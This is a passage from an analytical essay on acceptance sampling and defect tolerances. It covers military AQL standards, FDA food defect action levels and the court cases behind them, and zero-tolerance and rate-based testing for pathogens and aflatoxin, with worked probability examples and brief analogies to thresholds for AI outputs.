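The shop may care more about torches that don't light than about torches with scratched cases. It could treat failure to light as a major defect with an AQL of 1 percent, and scratches as a minor defect with an AQL of 4 percent. For letter K, the inspector would then accept a lot if the sample of 125 torches contained at most three major defectives and ten minor defectives. A torch with both faults counts as a major defective. The switching rules apply to each class separately, so a supplier could be under tightened inspection for scratches and normal inspection for failure to light. If the two AQLs lead to different sample sizes, the inspector may use the larger for both.

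The 1963 edition treated critical defects, such as a faulty battery that could make a torch explode, differently from other defects. The consumer's responsible authority could require the supplier to inspect every unit for them. The consumer could also inspect every unit itself and reject the whole lot as soon as it found a critical defect, or sample every lot and reject any whose sample contained one. A system built on AQLs could therefore still apply zero acceptance to the most dangerous defects. The 1989 edition kept the definition of a critical defect but dropped these provisions, and left the terms of government acceptance to each contract.

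Inspecting every unit protects users far better than a zero-acceptance sample does. If one torch in 1,000 had the dangerous battery, a sample of 125 with no defectives allowed would still pass 88 percent of lots. The aircraft industry inspected every item because of its strict safety requirements, according to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. But nobody can inspect every unit when the test destroys the product.

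### The objection that an AQL licenses defects

W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose ideas US manufacturers embraced in the 1980s, rejected acceptance sampling. According to Baudin, Deming called it a waste of money in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* and said it guaranteed that "some customers will get defective products." He proposed inspecting either every unit or none. The buyer divides the cost of inspecting one unit by the cost of accepting a defective one, and inspects every unit if the defect rate is above the result. If inspecting a unit costs 20 cents and accepting a defective one costs $20, the threshold is 1 percent.

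Baudin finds the formula logically sound but notes that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. The buyer also needs to know the defect rate, and for a new supplier a sample may be the cheapest way to estimate it. Deming's rule is most useful when the supplier's process is stable and well understood.

The Defense Department objected to the impression its own purchasing rules gave. Richter and Lorber describe plans that, like the shop's, accepted a lot with three defects in the sample and rejected one with four. Over the years, such plans led industry to believe that the department would tolerate less than the performance it had specified, and led Congress and the public to think that it would willingly pay for defective goods. In October 1986 the department told the people who wrote its specifications to remove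 AQLs. The foreword to MIL-STD-105E, issued in May 1989, said that military specifications should not require particular sampling plans or AQLs.

Carmen Liuzza and Geza Pap, who worked on quality assurance for the Army, explained the reasoning in *Accept-on-Zero Sampling Plans* (1999). They wrote that the department's contracts had always required every item to conform, but the sampling plans withdrew that requirement by allowing defectives in the sample that was supposed to prove conformity. A supplier facing a (100, 1) plan would conclude that the customer was happy with 1 percent defective. Both sides had also become skilled at explaining failed lots as statistical flukes that the department should buy anyway. Liuzza and Pap wanted every defective to lead to some action, even when the defect rate was low.

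The Department of Defense put this policy into a new standard, *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), which encourages suppliers to replace prescribed sampling with manufacturing process controls that prevent defects. Suppliers that cannot yet show such control must pass zero-acceptance plans, with larger samples for more important characteristics. The standard keeps the older idea of switching. The government may stop accepting a product after long periods of screening, and sampling restarts at the tightened stage.

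### What the standard says about a right to supply defectives

MIL-STD-105E (1989) directly answers the objection that an AQL permits defects. Clause 4.4.2 states that choosing or using an AQL does not imply that the contractor has "the right to supply any defective unit of product". This is broader than the 1963 version, which denied only a right to supply such units "knowingly". The 1963 edition also allowed the consumer to reject any defective unit found during inspection, even if the lot as a whole passed. The 1989 edition added that the government did not have to accept a lot just because it passed the contractor's sampling plan.

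These provisions make the supplier responsible for every unit and separately set the evidence an inspector needs to reject a whole lot. An AI rule could likewise require developers to correct every forbidden output they find and set a rate threshold above which a regulator acts against the whole system.

Clause 4.4.2 answers the objection legally, but it is less effective against Liuzza and Pap's complaint, which is about how people behave. A lot of 3,000 torches with a 1 percent defect rate contains 30 defective torches, and the sample will typically find one or two of them. The shop has the right to return the others but doesn't know which they are. A supplier who understands this may well treat 1 percent as the real requirement, regardless of the contract.

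### What zero acceptance costs

Removing the permitted defectives also changes the risks. The zero-acceptance plan for an AQL of 1 percent in the military tables is (13, 0), and it rejects about 12 percent of lots that are exactly 1 percent defective (1 minus 0.99 to the power of 13). The (125, 3) plan rejects about 4 percent of them. The smaller plan is also worse for the consumer, since it accepts 51 percent of lots that are 5 percent defective, while the larger plan accepts 13 percent. The Department of Defense's 1989 tables allowed users to replace a zero-acceptance plan with a larger one that permitted one defective. Here the replacement is (50, 1), which rejects 9 percent of lots that are 1 percent defective and accepts 28 percent of lots that are 5 percent defective.

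Keeping the sample at 125 and allowing no duds would protect the consumer well, but it would reject more than 70 percent of lots at a 1 percent defect rate. A supplier at that rate would have to cut it to about one in 3,200 to have as few lots rejected as under the (125, 3) plan. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the supplier's process can achieve. Liuzza and Pap say that the Defense Department was aiming for between one and 100 defectives per million. At 100 per million, the (125, 0) plan rejects only about 1 percent of lots, so the objection that it punishes good suppliers mostly no longer applies.

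Liuzza and Pap accept that a clean sample does not prove a clean lot, and that plans with a higher acceptance number distinguish better between good and bad lots. They defend zero acceptance by arguing that it changes what suppliers try to achieve. They also soften its consequences. Under MIL-STD-1916, if the sample contains a defective item, the government withholds acceptance and the supplier must act. The two sides may then agree to screen the lot, rework it, reject it or waive the requirement. These negotiations reduce unnecessary rejections, but they still allow the waivers that Liuzza and Pap criticised under the old system.

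The transition was expensive. Richter and Lorber report that a lack of guidance on zero-acceptance plans led contractors and government staff to inspect every item, an expense that sampling had originally avoided. Seymour Lorber was not an opponent of the change, having himself issued an Army policy to eliminate AQLs in 1989. The standards organisation ASTM publishes a civilian guide based on MIL-STD-1916, but it is not intended for destructive tests or for products that are impractical to screen.

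According to Vandenbemden, the military's 2008 cancellation notice for MIL-STD-105E recommended that purchasers use either MIL-STD-1916, which has zero-acceptance plans, or ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, the civilian standard that still contains the AQL tables.

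## Food defect action levels: a legal tolerance for harmless defects

Even a zero-acceptance plan passes a defective lot when the sample misses the defects. US food law is stricter on paper because it bans any defect. Under section 402(a)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a food is adulterated if it consists "in whole or in part" of filthy, putrid or decomposed matter. Taken literally, the Act makes it unlawful to sell a shipment of flour that contains one beetle fragment. The FDA and the courts have spent decades making this ban enforceable, and the defect action levels are the main result.

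### How the courts dealt with a ban on nearly all food

The Act also bans food that is "otherwise unfit for food". Owners of seized goods argued that the word "otherwise" limited the ban on filth to filth that made food unfit to eat. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in *United States v. Cases Containing Tomato Paste* (1954) that other courts had uniformly rejected this argument. The government had to prove only that the food contained filth or decomposed matter.

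Two years later, another federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, reluctantly agreed in *United States v. 1,500 Cases More or Less, Tomato Paste* (1956). The judges admitted that they could not explain why Congress had written "otherwise", but they saw a practical reason for the stricter reading. Nobody can inspect every can, so some substandard food will always reach the shops. If the legal standard is well above the purity that health requires, food that falls slightly short of it will still be safe. However, the judges also saw that a scientist with a microscope could find filth in almost any canned food, so the stricter reading would leave the FDA free to seize whatever it liked.

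The government seized about 10,370 cases of tomato paste from a cannery in Utah. To estimate how much rot had gone into the paste, analysts used the Howard mold count, the percentage of microscope fields that contain at least a minimum amount of mold. The FDA, with the industry's cooperation, had announced that it would not seize tomato paste on mold count alone unless the count was over 40 percent. The Seventh Circuit adopted this figure as the legal limit. Congress had told the agency to set tolerances for unavoidable poisons in food, and the judges thought it would have wanted tolerances for harmless filth too if anyone had raised the matter.

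The cannery marked its cans with codes, each covering a period of production, so a code was in effect a lot. All the October codes averaged above 40 percent, and all the September codes averaged below it. The trial judge had condemned only four of the October codes. The appeals court condemned all the October codes and released the September paste.

The owner objected that the mold count had a large margin of error and that new counts might come in below 40. The judges replied that new counts might just as easily be higher, and that the government and the industry must have allowed for error when they chose the limit. They cited no evidence of such an allowance, and the chance of a higher count does not help an owner whose product is just inside the limit. If errors are equally likely in both directions and large compared with the distance from the limit, paste with a true count of 39 percent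 will fail almost half the time. Still, the court had a good reason not to excuse a count of 41 as trivial, because once a judge adds a further allowance to a published limit, people have to guess what the real limit is.

No such limit existed for insect and worm fragments. The judges relied on a chemist from a can manufacturer, who compared the September codes with other tomato paste he had seen. None of the counts he was shown exceeded six worm fragments, and he considered the first code, which had four, a good pack. The court agreed that the amounts were insignificant.

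The FDA's limit for moldy coffee caused a different problem, because the owner had never heard of it. *United States v. 484 Bags, More or Less* (1969), a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, describes a shipment of 500 bags of Brazilian coffee that reached New Orleans in September 1965. Hurricane Betsy struck a few days later, and the government seized 484 bags of the water-damaged coffee. The owner had the beans dried and later brushed to remove the mold. The government told the court that it tolerated up to 10 percent moldy beans and that its samples averaged 15.1 percent moldy. The trial judge nevertheless found the coffee fit for food and ordered it exported to a country that grew no coffee.

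In *United States v. 484 Bags, More or Less* (1970), the Fifth Circuit set this order aside because the trial judge had asked whether the coffee was unfit to eat instead of whether it was decomposed. The judges had some sympathy for the owner, who had paid for government-supervised cleaning without knowing what tolerance the coffee had to meet. They said he was entitled to know it for the rest of the case, but did not decide whether the FDA had to publish it. They also held that a court could apply a stricter limit than the FDA's, so a food could meet the FDA's tolerance and still be adulterated. They called a court's power to apply a looser limit "less certain".

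Two later trial courts had to decide what happens when the FDA has set no level. *United States v. Capital City Foods, Inc* (1972), in the US District Court for the District of North Dakota, was a criminal case against a creamery and its manager. Analysts had examined 4,125 grams of butter, a little over nine pounds, and found 28 particles. Twelve were fly hairs, 11 were unidentified insect fragments, and the rest were moth scales, bits of feather and a rabbit hair. The government argued that, without a published tolerance, the limit was zero, but it had weakened its case by letting the butter go on sale. Judge Van Sickle found the defendants not guilty because about three particles per pound was "a trifle" and the government had not shown that the creamery could have kept them out.

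In the other case, *United States v. General Foods Corp* (1978), the FDA tried to stop the company from shipping about 1.8 million pounds of frozen green beans, worth some $1.3 million. Inspectors had seen green slime on the conveyor belts, and samples of the beans contained fragments of *Geotrichum*, a harmless mold that grows on food machinery and that cheesemakers use to cure Brie. The company argued that it was unfair to prosecute when the FDA had never set a level for this mold in beans. Judge Munson, of the US District Court for the Northern District of New York, rejected the argument. He held that the FDA had no duty to set levels for filth and that a law banning all filth is not vague. But he still ruled for the company, because experts on both sides agreed that some *Geotrichum* was unavoidable in a bean plant and there was little or no evidence that better manufacturing practice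 would have lowered the amounts found.

Judges therefore treated an action level as strong evidence of the legal limit, but neither the FDA nor a food company could rely on it completely. Where no level existed, the outcome depended on expert testimony about how much filth was normal and how much was avoidable. Companies then had a defence whose strength they could not easily assess before a trial, and the FDA could not win just by finding filth.

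### The conditions attached to an action level

The FDA's *Food Defect Levels Handbook* lists the current levels. Some are defect rates like the torch shop's. Cocoa beans, for example, reach the level if more than 4 percent are moldy. Others count defects by weight, such as an average of 60 insect fragments per 100 grams of chocolate or 400 per 50 grams of ground cinnamon. Per gram, the cinnamon limit is about 13 times as high. A fragment is no more dangerous in chocolate than in cinnamon, so the difference presumably reflects what processors can achieve, and perhaps how little cinnamon people eat.

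These levels apply only to natural or unavoidable defects that pose no health hazard. The FDA says it sets them because it is economically impractical to grow, harvest or process raw products with no such defects. The agency can act against a food that would harm consumers whatever its defect count, and it regulates dangerous contaminants under separate rules.

A count below the level is not a complete defence either, because the manufacturer must always use quality controls that reduce unavoidable defects to the lowest level currently feasible. This requirement answers Liuzza and Pap's complaint about military sampling, that a supplier will treat the permitted number as the target. The FDA warns manufacturers against assuming they need only stay just below the level, and says that average defects are "actually much lower". If other chocolate makers can achieve ten fragments per 100 grams,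 one that settles for 50 is breaking the rule. This is hard to prove, because there is no published figure for what is feasible. The government failed in the green bean case because it lacked such evidence.

Under section 402(a)(4) of the Act, a food is also adulterated if somebody prepared, packed or held it in insanitary conditions that may have contaminated it with filth, even if the FDA finds no filth in the finished food. A factory with a rat problem therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its flour contains few rodent hairs. The provision lets the agency regulate the process as well as the product, but it has been difficult to use. In the tomato paste case, the government pointed to flies in the sorting room and to trash and broken toilets at a labor camp 150 to 200 feet from the cannery. A state inspector testified that there was no fly problem, and the government lost on this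 charge. It lost again over the slime at the green bean plant, where tests showed very low levels of living bacteria.

The last condition is a ban on blending. Suppose a chocolate maker mixes one tonne containing 90 insect fragments per 100 grams with two tonnes containing 30. The mixture averages 50, below the action level of 60, but it is still adulterated, whatever its final count. Without this ban, a company with enough clean product could sell any bad lot by diluting it. A rate threshold for AI has a similar weakness if adding harmless outputs can lower the rate of forbidden ones.

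Food companies objected that the ban forces them to destroy food that blending could make safe. FDA replied in the preamble to its *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacturing, Packing, or Holding Human Food* (1986) that safety was not its only concern, since a safe mixture could still be adulterated. It acknowledged that it had occasionally allowed companies to blend food that was unavoidably contaminated with a poisonous substance, but only if the blend was safe and destroying the original food threatened a substantial effect on the national food supply. It made no such exception for harmless filth. Treating harmless filth more strictly than poison makes sense if the ban is meant to stop companies from selling a lot that they should have kept clean, as well as to protect health.

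### Which regulation now applies

These conditions appear in two sections of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The newer section, 117.110, *Defect action levels*, now governs. Section 110.110, *Natural or unavoidable defects in food for human use*, is older, but it was still in the online code in July 2026 and the Handbook still cites it.

The overlap was meant to be temporary. The FDA created part 117 in 2015 to replace the manufacturing rules in part 110, and planned to delete part 110 in September 2018. It then gave some businesses extra time to comply, the last of them until 27 January 2020. Deleting part 110 on schedule would have left those businesses with no manufacturing rules in the meantime, so the FDA cancelled the deletion in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2018). It said it would remove part 110 separately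 once every business had reached its deadline. The last deadline passed more than six years ago, but part 110 has not been removed.

Both versions include the duty to reach the lowest feasible level and the ban on blending. Section 110.110 adds that the FDA sets maximum defect levels, uses them when deciding whether to recommend regulatory action, and may change them as technology improves. It also states that a food below the level can still be adulterated because of insanitary conditions or poor manufacturing practice.

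Section 117.110 leaves all of this out and refers to the Handbook only for "examples" of defect levels that may make food adulterated. The older rule bans blending food that is above the current action level, while the newer one bans blending food with enough defects to make it adulterated, so it can cover foods for which the FDA has published no action level. The change matters less for insanitary conditions, because the Act itself makes them a violation. The newer text keeps the duties but gives the action levels a slightly smaller role.

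### Where the numbers come from

The FDA has said little about how it arrives at a level. After the agency proposed the older regulation in 1979, a critic complained that the levels were artificial values set without a public hearing. In its 1986 preamble, the FDA replied that it based them on plant inspections, surveys and research, sometimes done with industry, universities or other government agencies. It added that the levels did not require a hearing because they were guidance on whether a defect might make a product adulterated, not binding rules.

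The same survey can lead to very different limits, depending on how much of the existing product the regulator is willing to reject. If the FDA measured 1,000 lots of chocolate, it could set the level so that 100 of them would fail, or only one. Neither the agency's 1986 reply nor the introduction to the Handbook gives the share of lots that the FDA intended to fail, so a manufacturer can look up the limit but can't tell how strict the FDA meant it to be.

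According to the Handbook, average defect levels are much lower than the action levels. Diet Detective's *The Unwelcome Food "Additive"*, an undated newspaper-style column, reports that the FDA puts typical defects at about 10 percent of the action levels, while other experts say they could be as high as 40 percent. The column is a weak source for either figure. If the figures are roughly right, ordinary chocolate contains roughly six to 24 insect fragments per 100 grams, and only unusually bad lots exceed the action level.

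### Working out the risks for chocolate

For chocolate, the FDA specifies how much an analyst must examine, so a reader can calculate the risks that the agency doesn't state. The analyst takes six 100-gram subsamples. The chocolate reaches the action level if they average 60 or more insect fragments each, which is a total of 360 or more.

Suppose each fragment's position in the lot is independent of the others. The total in the six subsamples then follows the same Poisson formula as the number of duds in a sample of torches. Its mean is six times the lot's true average per 100 grams, and its standard deviation, the usual measure of chance variation, is the square root of that mean. If the true average is 55 fragments per 100 grams, the expected total is 330, with a standard deviation of about 18. A total of 360 is about 1.6 standard deviations higher, and the analyst will count that many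 or more about 5 percent of the time. If the true average is 65, the expected total is 390, with a standard deviation of about 20, and the count will reach 360 about 94 percent of the time. If the true average is exactly 60, the count will reach 360 about half the time.

If the FDA regarded 55 as satisfactory and 65 as unsatisfactory, the test would have a producer's risk of about 5 percent and a consumer's risk of about 6 percent. These are similar to the conventional risks in lot inspection, but the FDA has never named a satisfactory and an unsatisfactory level. Most of the test's precision comes from the amount of chocolate examined. With only one 100-gram subsample and the same limit of 60, the lot at 55 would fail 27 percent of the time and the lot at 65 would pass 25 percent of the time.

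### What clumping does to the test

Insect fragments probably don't occur independently, because many come from the same insect. The chemist in the tomato paste case testified that one corn earworm in a tomato might leave 150 to 200 fragments in the finished paste. If mixing doesn't spread these evenly, one subsample may contain many fragments and the next hardly any.

The green bean samples had very uneven counts. In the worst of the five samples, six subsamples averaged 500 mold fragments per 500 grams but ranged from 133 to 2,146. The five lower subsamples therefore averaged about 170, so an inspector who missed the highest one would have reported about a third of the six-subsample average. The chemist counted a tenth of the liquid from each subsample and multiplied by ten, which adds some scatter, but far too little to explain a sixteenfold range. These counts show that clumping can be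 severe, but not how severe it is in liquid chocolate, where insect fragments probably clump less than mold does on wet belts.

Suppose the fragments in chocolate always come in clumps of four, and the clumps are scattered independently. The lot's true average is unchanged, but the standard deviation of the total count doubles. The test then becomes more likely to reject lots whose true average is below the limit and to accept lots whose true average is above it.

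The FDA's enforcement guide, *CPG Sec 515.700 Chocolate & Chocolate Liquor* (1985), adds a second test that the Handbook doesn't mention. The agency can act if any subsample contains 90 or more fragments, even if the average is below 60. When fragments are independent, this test rarely matters, because at a true average of 60 the chance that any of the six subsamples reaches 90 is only about one in 1,000. The table shows the chance that a lot fails with and without clumping.

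| True average per 100 g | Independent fragments | Clumps of four, average test only | Clumps of four, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 0.1% | 5% | 7% |
| 55 | 5% | 22% | 25% |
| 60 | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| 65 | 94% | 79% | 80% |
| 70 | 99.9% | 94% | 94% |

Clumping makes the range of true averages where the result is uncertain about twice as wide. The chance of failing the test based on the average rises from 5 to 94 percent between true averages of 55 and 65 if fragments are independent, but between 50 and 70 if they come in clumps of four. With clumping, a lot at 55 is about four times as likely to fail as it would be with independent fragments, and a lot at 65 is more than three times as likely to pass. The analyst would have to examine four times as much chocolate to restore the original precision.

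The single-subsample limit protects consumers from a lot that is clean on average but very dirty in places, though it doesn't restore that precision. Suppose one subsample contains 95 fragments and the other five contain 20 each. The average is only 32.5, but the lot fails. The 2005 text of FDA's *CPG Sec. 515.775 Cocoa Powder, Press Cake* takes the same approach, with limits of 75 fragments per 50 grams on average and 125 in any one subsample. In both cases, a company whose product is acceptable overall but uneven faces a slightly higher producer's risk.

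### A limit that depends on its method

A precise count is useful only if everyone counts the same way. At the green bean trial, the only existing level for *Geotrichum* was a Howard mold count of 20 percent for crushed and canned pineapple. The two sides tried to convert this into fragments per 500 grams to compare it with the beans. The company's expert calculated that 20 percent equaled 200,000 fragments. A government expert tested 12 pineapple samples by both methods and found that a count of about 19 percent corresponded to an average of 1,662 fragments, with individual results from 127 to 6,843.

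The two estimates differ by a factor of about 120. The beans were almost clean under the first estimate, but the worst subsample exceeded the pineapple limit under the second. It was also unclear whether a level for an acidic fruit should apply to beans, in which different organisms thrive. The US District Court for the Northern District of New York noted these difficulties and based its decision on what a bean-processing plant could avoid. The Handbook avoids some of these problems by giving a method of analysis with the limit for each defect.

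### Discretion in place of a stated risk

MIL-STD-105E included curves that showed a supplier its chance of rejection. A food manufacturer has to rely on the FDA's judgment, because the agency may overlook minor violations. The FDA describes the chocolate limits as criteria for requesting a seizure. Its field staff make these requests in consultation with other FDA offices. If a lot averages 61 insect fragments per 100 grams and the manufacturer has a good record, the FDA can decide not to act. This discretion provides the margin for error that a sampling plan would build into its numbers.

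The unstated producer's risk probably matters little to most companies. If ordinary chocolate really contains no more than 24 fragments per 100 grams, six subsamples should contain at most about 144 in total, and chance alone will almost never raise that to 360, even if the fragments come in clumps of four. The risk matters mainly to companies close to the limit, which are also the most likely to be neglecting their duty to reach the lowest feasible level.

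The drawback is that nobody outside the agency can calculate how often it will excuse a result just over the limit, or check whether it treats two companies with the same result alike. The coffee owner's complaint about a secret tolerance applies here in a milder form. Consumers know even less about their own risk. The 94 percent chance of catching chocolate at 65 fragments applies only to lots that the FDA examines, and for the rest, consumers depend mostly on the manufacturer's own controls.

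## Hazardous contaminants: zero tolerance and limits on a plant's rate

The FDA can usually overlook 59 insect fragments in 100 grams of chocolate because they harm nobody. For contaminants that can injure people, regulators use two stricter kinds of rule. Under the first, they condemn a lot if a test detects any of the contaminant. Under the second, they limit how often a plant's product may test positive over a series of samples. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) has applied both to raw ground beef. The beef is adulterated if it contains the bacterium *E. coli* O157:H7, but it may lawfully contain *Salmonella*, so the USDA tried to limit the share of each plant's samples that tested positive for *Salmonella*.

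### Zero tolerance is still a sampling plan

The USDA declared *E. coli* O157:H7 an adulterant in ground beef in 1994, after undercooked hamburgers caused a fatal outbreak. US regulators also condemn ready-to-eat food, such as sliced deli meat, if it contains any *Listeria monocytogenes*, a bacterium that can kill newborn babies and older people. Both policies are called "zero tolerance".

Zero tolerance means that the law permits no contamination, but inspectors still have to sample because the test uses up the food. A common plan for beef trimmings, the scraps that processors grind into hamburger, takes 60 pieces from a lot and rejects the lot if the laboratory detects O157:H7 in any of them. In the notation of lot inspection, this is a (60, 0) plan. If 5 percent of the pieces in the lot are contaminated, the chance that all 60 are clean is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 percent. If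 1 percent are contaminated, the chance is 55 percent, and if one in 1,000 is, it is 94 percent. Sixty clean samples are therefore good evidence that less than 5 percent of the lot is contaminated, but weak evidence that less than 1 percent is. These figures assume that the laboratory never misses the bacterium.

Zero tolerance shifts all the risk of sampling error to consumers. When any contamination is unlawful, the only satisfactory rate is zero, and a lot with no contamination can fail only if the laboratory makes a mistake. But consumers may still receive a contaminated lot whose samples happened to be clean.

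How strict a zero-tolerance rule is also depends on how much food the laboratory tests. A typical *Listeria* test checks a 25-gram portion, so a lot with one bacterium per kilogram will usually pass. The European Union and Canada allow up to 100 colony-forming units (CFU) per gram in foods in which *Listeria* cannot grow. A colony-forming unit is a living cell, or a clump of them, that grows into a visible colony. Such a food with 50 CFU per gram would be lawful in the European Union but adulterated in the United States.

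Zero tolerance can stop a contaminated lot only if somebody tests it in time. In May 2026 the USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) warned the public about a batch of headcheese, a cooked pork deli meat (Perishable News, 2026, *FSIS Issues Public Health Alert for Headcheese Deli Meat Products*). Investigators had found *Listeria* in an unopened package while looking into three illnesses in Illinois. By then the meat, made in January, was past its March use-by date and no longer on sale. The USDA has since planned more testing at deli counters, one of several changes after a deadly 2024 outbreak from Boar's Head deli meat (Beach, 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

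### Plans that become stricter as the hazard becomes worse

The Codex Alimentarius (the international food code) and the International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods (ICMSF, a group of scientists) describe sampling plans for bacteria with up to four numbers. As in lot inspection, n is the number of samples and c is the most that may be unsatisfactory. The limit m separates satisfactory samples from unsatisfactory ones. Some plans add a higher limit, M, which no sample may exceed.

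A *two-class plan* uses only m, so each sample either passes or fails. For a dangerous bacterium, m usually means no detection in 25 grams, and c is 0. A *three-class plan* uses both m and M, and allows up to c samples to fall between them. Suppose n is 5, c is 1, m is no detection in 25 grams, and M is 100 CFU per gram. The lot passes if one sample contains 10 CFU per gram and the other four are clean. It fails if two samples contain 10 CFU per gram, or if any sample contains 150 CFU per gram.

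The ICMSF sorts foods into 15 cases by how serious the hazard is and whether later handling will reduce or increase it. Cases 1 to 9 cover spoilage to moderate hazards and use three-class plans, which tolerate some marginal samples. Cases 10 to 15 cover serious and severe hazards and use two-class plans with c = 0. Chen, Pouillot and Van Doren (2025), in *Modeling the Impact of Between-lot and Within-lot Variability in Listeria monocytogenes Contamination*, note that draft FDA guidance and USDA guidance both list the plans for cases 10 to 15 as options for testing ready-to-eat food. The chances in the table follow from the zero-acceptance formula.

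| Hazard | Effect of later handling | Samples (n) | Chance of accepting a lot with 5% of units contaminated | Contamination rate that the plan catches 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Reduces the hazard | 5 | 77% | 45% |
| Serious | No change | 10 | 60% | 26% |
| Serious | May increase it | 20 | 36% | 14% |
| Severe | Reduces the hazard | 15 | 46% | 18% |
| Severe | No change | 30 | 21% | 9.5% |
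| Severe | May increase it | 60 | 5% | 4.9% |

All six plans officially allow no contamination, but the weakest will usually accept a lot in which one unit in 20 is contaminated. The ICMSF bases the sample size on the severity of the hazard, and the sample size determines how much contamination can go unnoticed. This is more transparent than a ban alone, because a reader can calculate the consumer's risk from the sample size, n.

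### What testing every lot would achieve

Calculations like these give the chance of catching a bad lot but not the number of illnesses that testing prevents. Chen and Van Doren of the FDA and Pouillot, a consultant, tried to estimate that number for *Listeria* in ready-to-eat foods that do not support its growth. They took contamination rates from a survey of more than 27,000 samples bought in US shops. The share of 25-gram samples containing *Listeria* ranged from 0.15 percent for dairy foods to 0.61 percent for a mixed group of other foods. Their computer model simulated testing lots of 10,000 units under various plans and predicted the number of illnesses per billion servings.

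The model favored testing by assuming that somebody tested every lot and replaced each one that failed with uncontaminated food. Even so, testing five 25-gram samples per lot and allowing no positives prevented only 1 to 3 percent of predicted illnesses in the four food groups. For seafood, predicted illnesses fell from 17.0 to 16.5 cases per billion servings, and producers lost 2.5 percent of their lots. The reduction was small because, with *Listeria* in 0.573 percent of seafood samples, the binomial formula gives only about a 2.8 percent chance that five samples will include at least one positive.

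That result depends heavily on the assumption that every lot in a food group had the same share of contaminated units. Chen and colleagues assumed this because they did not know how the contaminated units were distributed. If all lots are equally bad, no test can pick out the worst ones. When they instead put all the contamination in a tenth of the lots, the same plan prevented about 7 percent of illnesses from dairy food instead of 1 percent. In a hypothetical food supply where the concentration of bacteria varied widely between lots, it prevented 93 percent of cases among people aged 65 and over. Lot testing is useful when a few lots are very bad, but the survey could not show how often that is true.

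They also considered lots in which a small share of units are heavily contaminated. When that share was 5 percent, five 25-gram samples prevented 24 percent of illnesses and ten 5-gram samples prevented 41 percent. The ten samples contain less than half as much food but come from twice as many places. The zero-acceptance formula gives almost the same figures, because five samples miss every bad unit 77 percent of the time and ten miss every one 60 percent of the time. When 40 percent of units were heavily contaminated, a level the researchers included to represent outbreaks, the ten small samples prevented more than 99 percent of illnesses.

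The upper limit in a three-class plan is most useful for these uneven lots. Suppose 1 percent of units contain 100 CFU per gram and the rest contain very little. A plan that takes five samples and allows one positive rejects 0.3 percent of lots and prevents almost no illness. With an upper limit of 20 CFU per gram, the same plan rejects 5.0 percent of lots and prevents nearly as much illness as a plan that allows no positives, which rejects 6.3 percent. A producer would lose fewer lots for slight contamination, with little added risk to consumers.

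What happens to food after testing can affect the risk of illness far more than the testing does. In one scenario, sampling reduced the predicted illnesses from 1.18 to 1.06 per billion servings. If the *Listeria* then multiplied tenfold before anyone ate the food, the prediction rose to 9.67.

Chen and colleagues conclude that testing finished food is best suited to checking whether a producer's other controls work. They expect its main benefit to be indirect, since a producer that keeps losing lots has a reason to find and remove the source of the bacteria. That is plausible, and Dodge and Romig made much the same argument about the cost of screening. However, the model did not simulate how producers respond, so it does not estimate this benefit.

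### How a few nuts can defeat a small sample

Aflatoxins are poisons that certain molds produce on nuts and grain, and they can cause liver cancer. The FDA's limit for most food is an average of 20 parts per billion, so an accepted lot may contain some aflatoxin. A few moldy nuts can hold nearly all the poison in a lot. Insect fragments in clumps of four made the chocolate test less precise, but aflatoxin can be so concentrated that a small sample is nearly useless.

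Suppose one peanut in 10,000 contains 200,000 parts per billion and the rest contain none. If all the nuts weigh the same, the lot averages 20 parts per billion, which is the limit. An inspector grinds 5,000 peanuts together, roughly 2.5 kilograms, and measures the average. About 61 percent of the time, the sample contains no bad nuts and the reading is zero. If it contains one, the reading is 40, twice the limit. Each bad nut adds 40 to the reading, so no sample of this size can give the true average of 20.

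The same sample can misjudge lots on either side of the limit. A lot at half the limit has one bad nut in 20,000, and it will fail 22 percent of the time because the sample contains at least one bad nut. A lot at three times the limit has three bad nuts in 10,000, and it will pass 22 percent of the time because the sample contains none. With ten times as many peanuts in the sample, the better lot would fail about 4 percent of the time and the worse one would pass 0.3 percent of the time.

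Even a sample of five thousand nuts gives an imprecise result here, because precision depends on the number of bad nuts in the sample, which is usually zero or one. The inspector also has to grind the whole sample finely before measuring, or the small portion that goes into the instrument will have the same problem. In real lots, unlike in this example, contaminated nuts vary greatly in how much poison they contain, which adds further error.

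### Limiting the rate of positive samples from a plant

The USDA could not ban *Salmonella* from raw meat, because much of the supply contained it. In 1996 FSIS required meat and poultry plants to identify the points where contamination could occur and control them, an approach called hazard analysis and critical control points. To check the results, FSIS tested finished products for *Salmonella* and set a performance standard for each type of product. It based the standards on the national rate of positive samples, so they reflected what the industry was achieving rather than an estimate of what was safe.

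Inspectors collected samples in sets, usually one a day, and counted the positives.

| Product | Performance standard | Samples in a set | Positives allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer and heifer carcasses | 1.0% | 82 | 1 |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 53 | 5 |
| Broiler chicken carcasses | 20.0% | 51 | 12 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 53 | 29 |

Five positives in 53 is 9.4 percent, which is above the 7.5 percent standard. FSIS allowed this margin so that a plant operating exactly at the standard would pass a set about 80 percent of the time. FSIS would stop inspecting a plant only if the plant failed three sets in a row, and a plant cannot sell meat without inspection. The next table shows how the plan and the three-set rule work together for ground beef, assuming the plant's rate stays constant.

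| True rate of positive samples | Chance of passing one set | Chance of failing three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.5% | almost none |
| 7.5% | 80% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 56% | 8% |
| 15% | 17% | 56% |
| 20% | 3% | 91% |

A plant exactly at the standard has a 20 percent chance of failing a single set of tests (the producer's risk), but less than a 1 percent chance of failing all three sets and incurring the main penalty. This protection for producers increases the risk to consumers, because a plant with a contamination rate twice the standard has a 44 percent chance of avoiding that penalty. The plant can also sell its beef while testing continues, since a positive sample does not condemn the lot it came from.

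### Supreme Beef and the contamination that came with the meat

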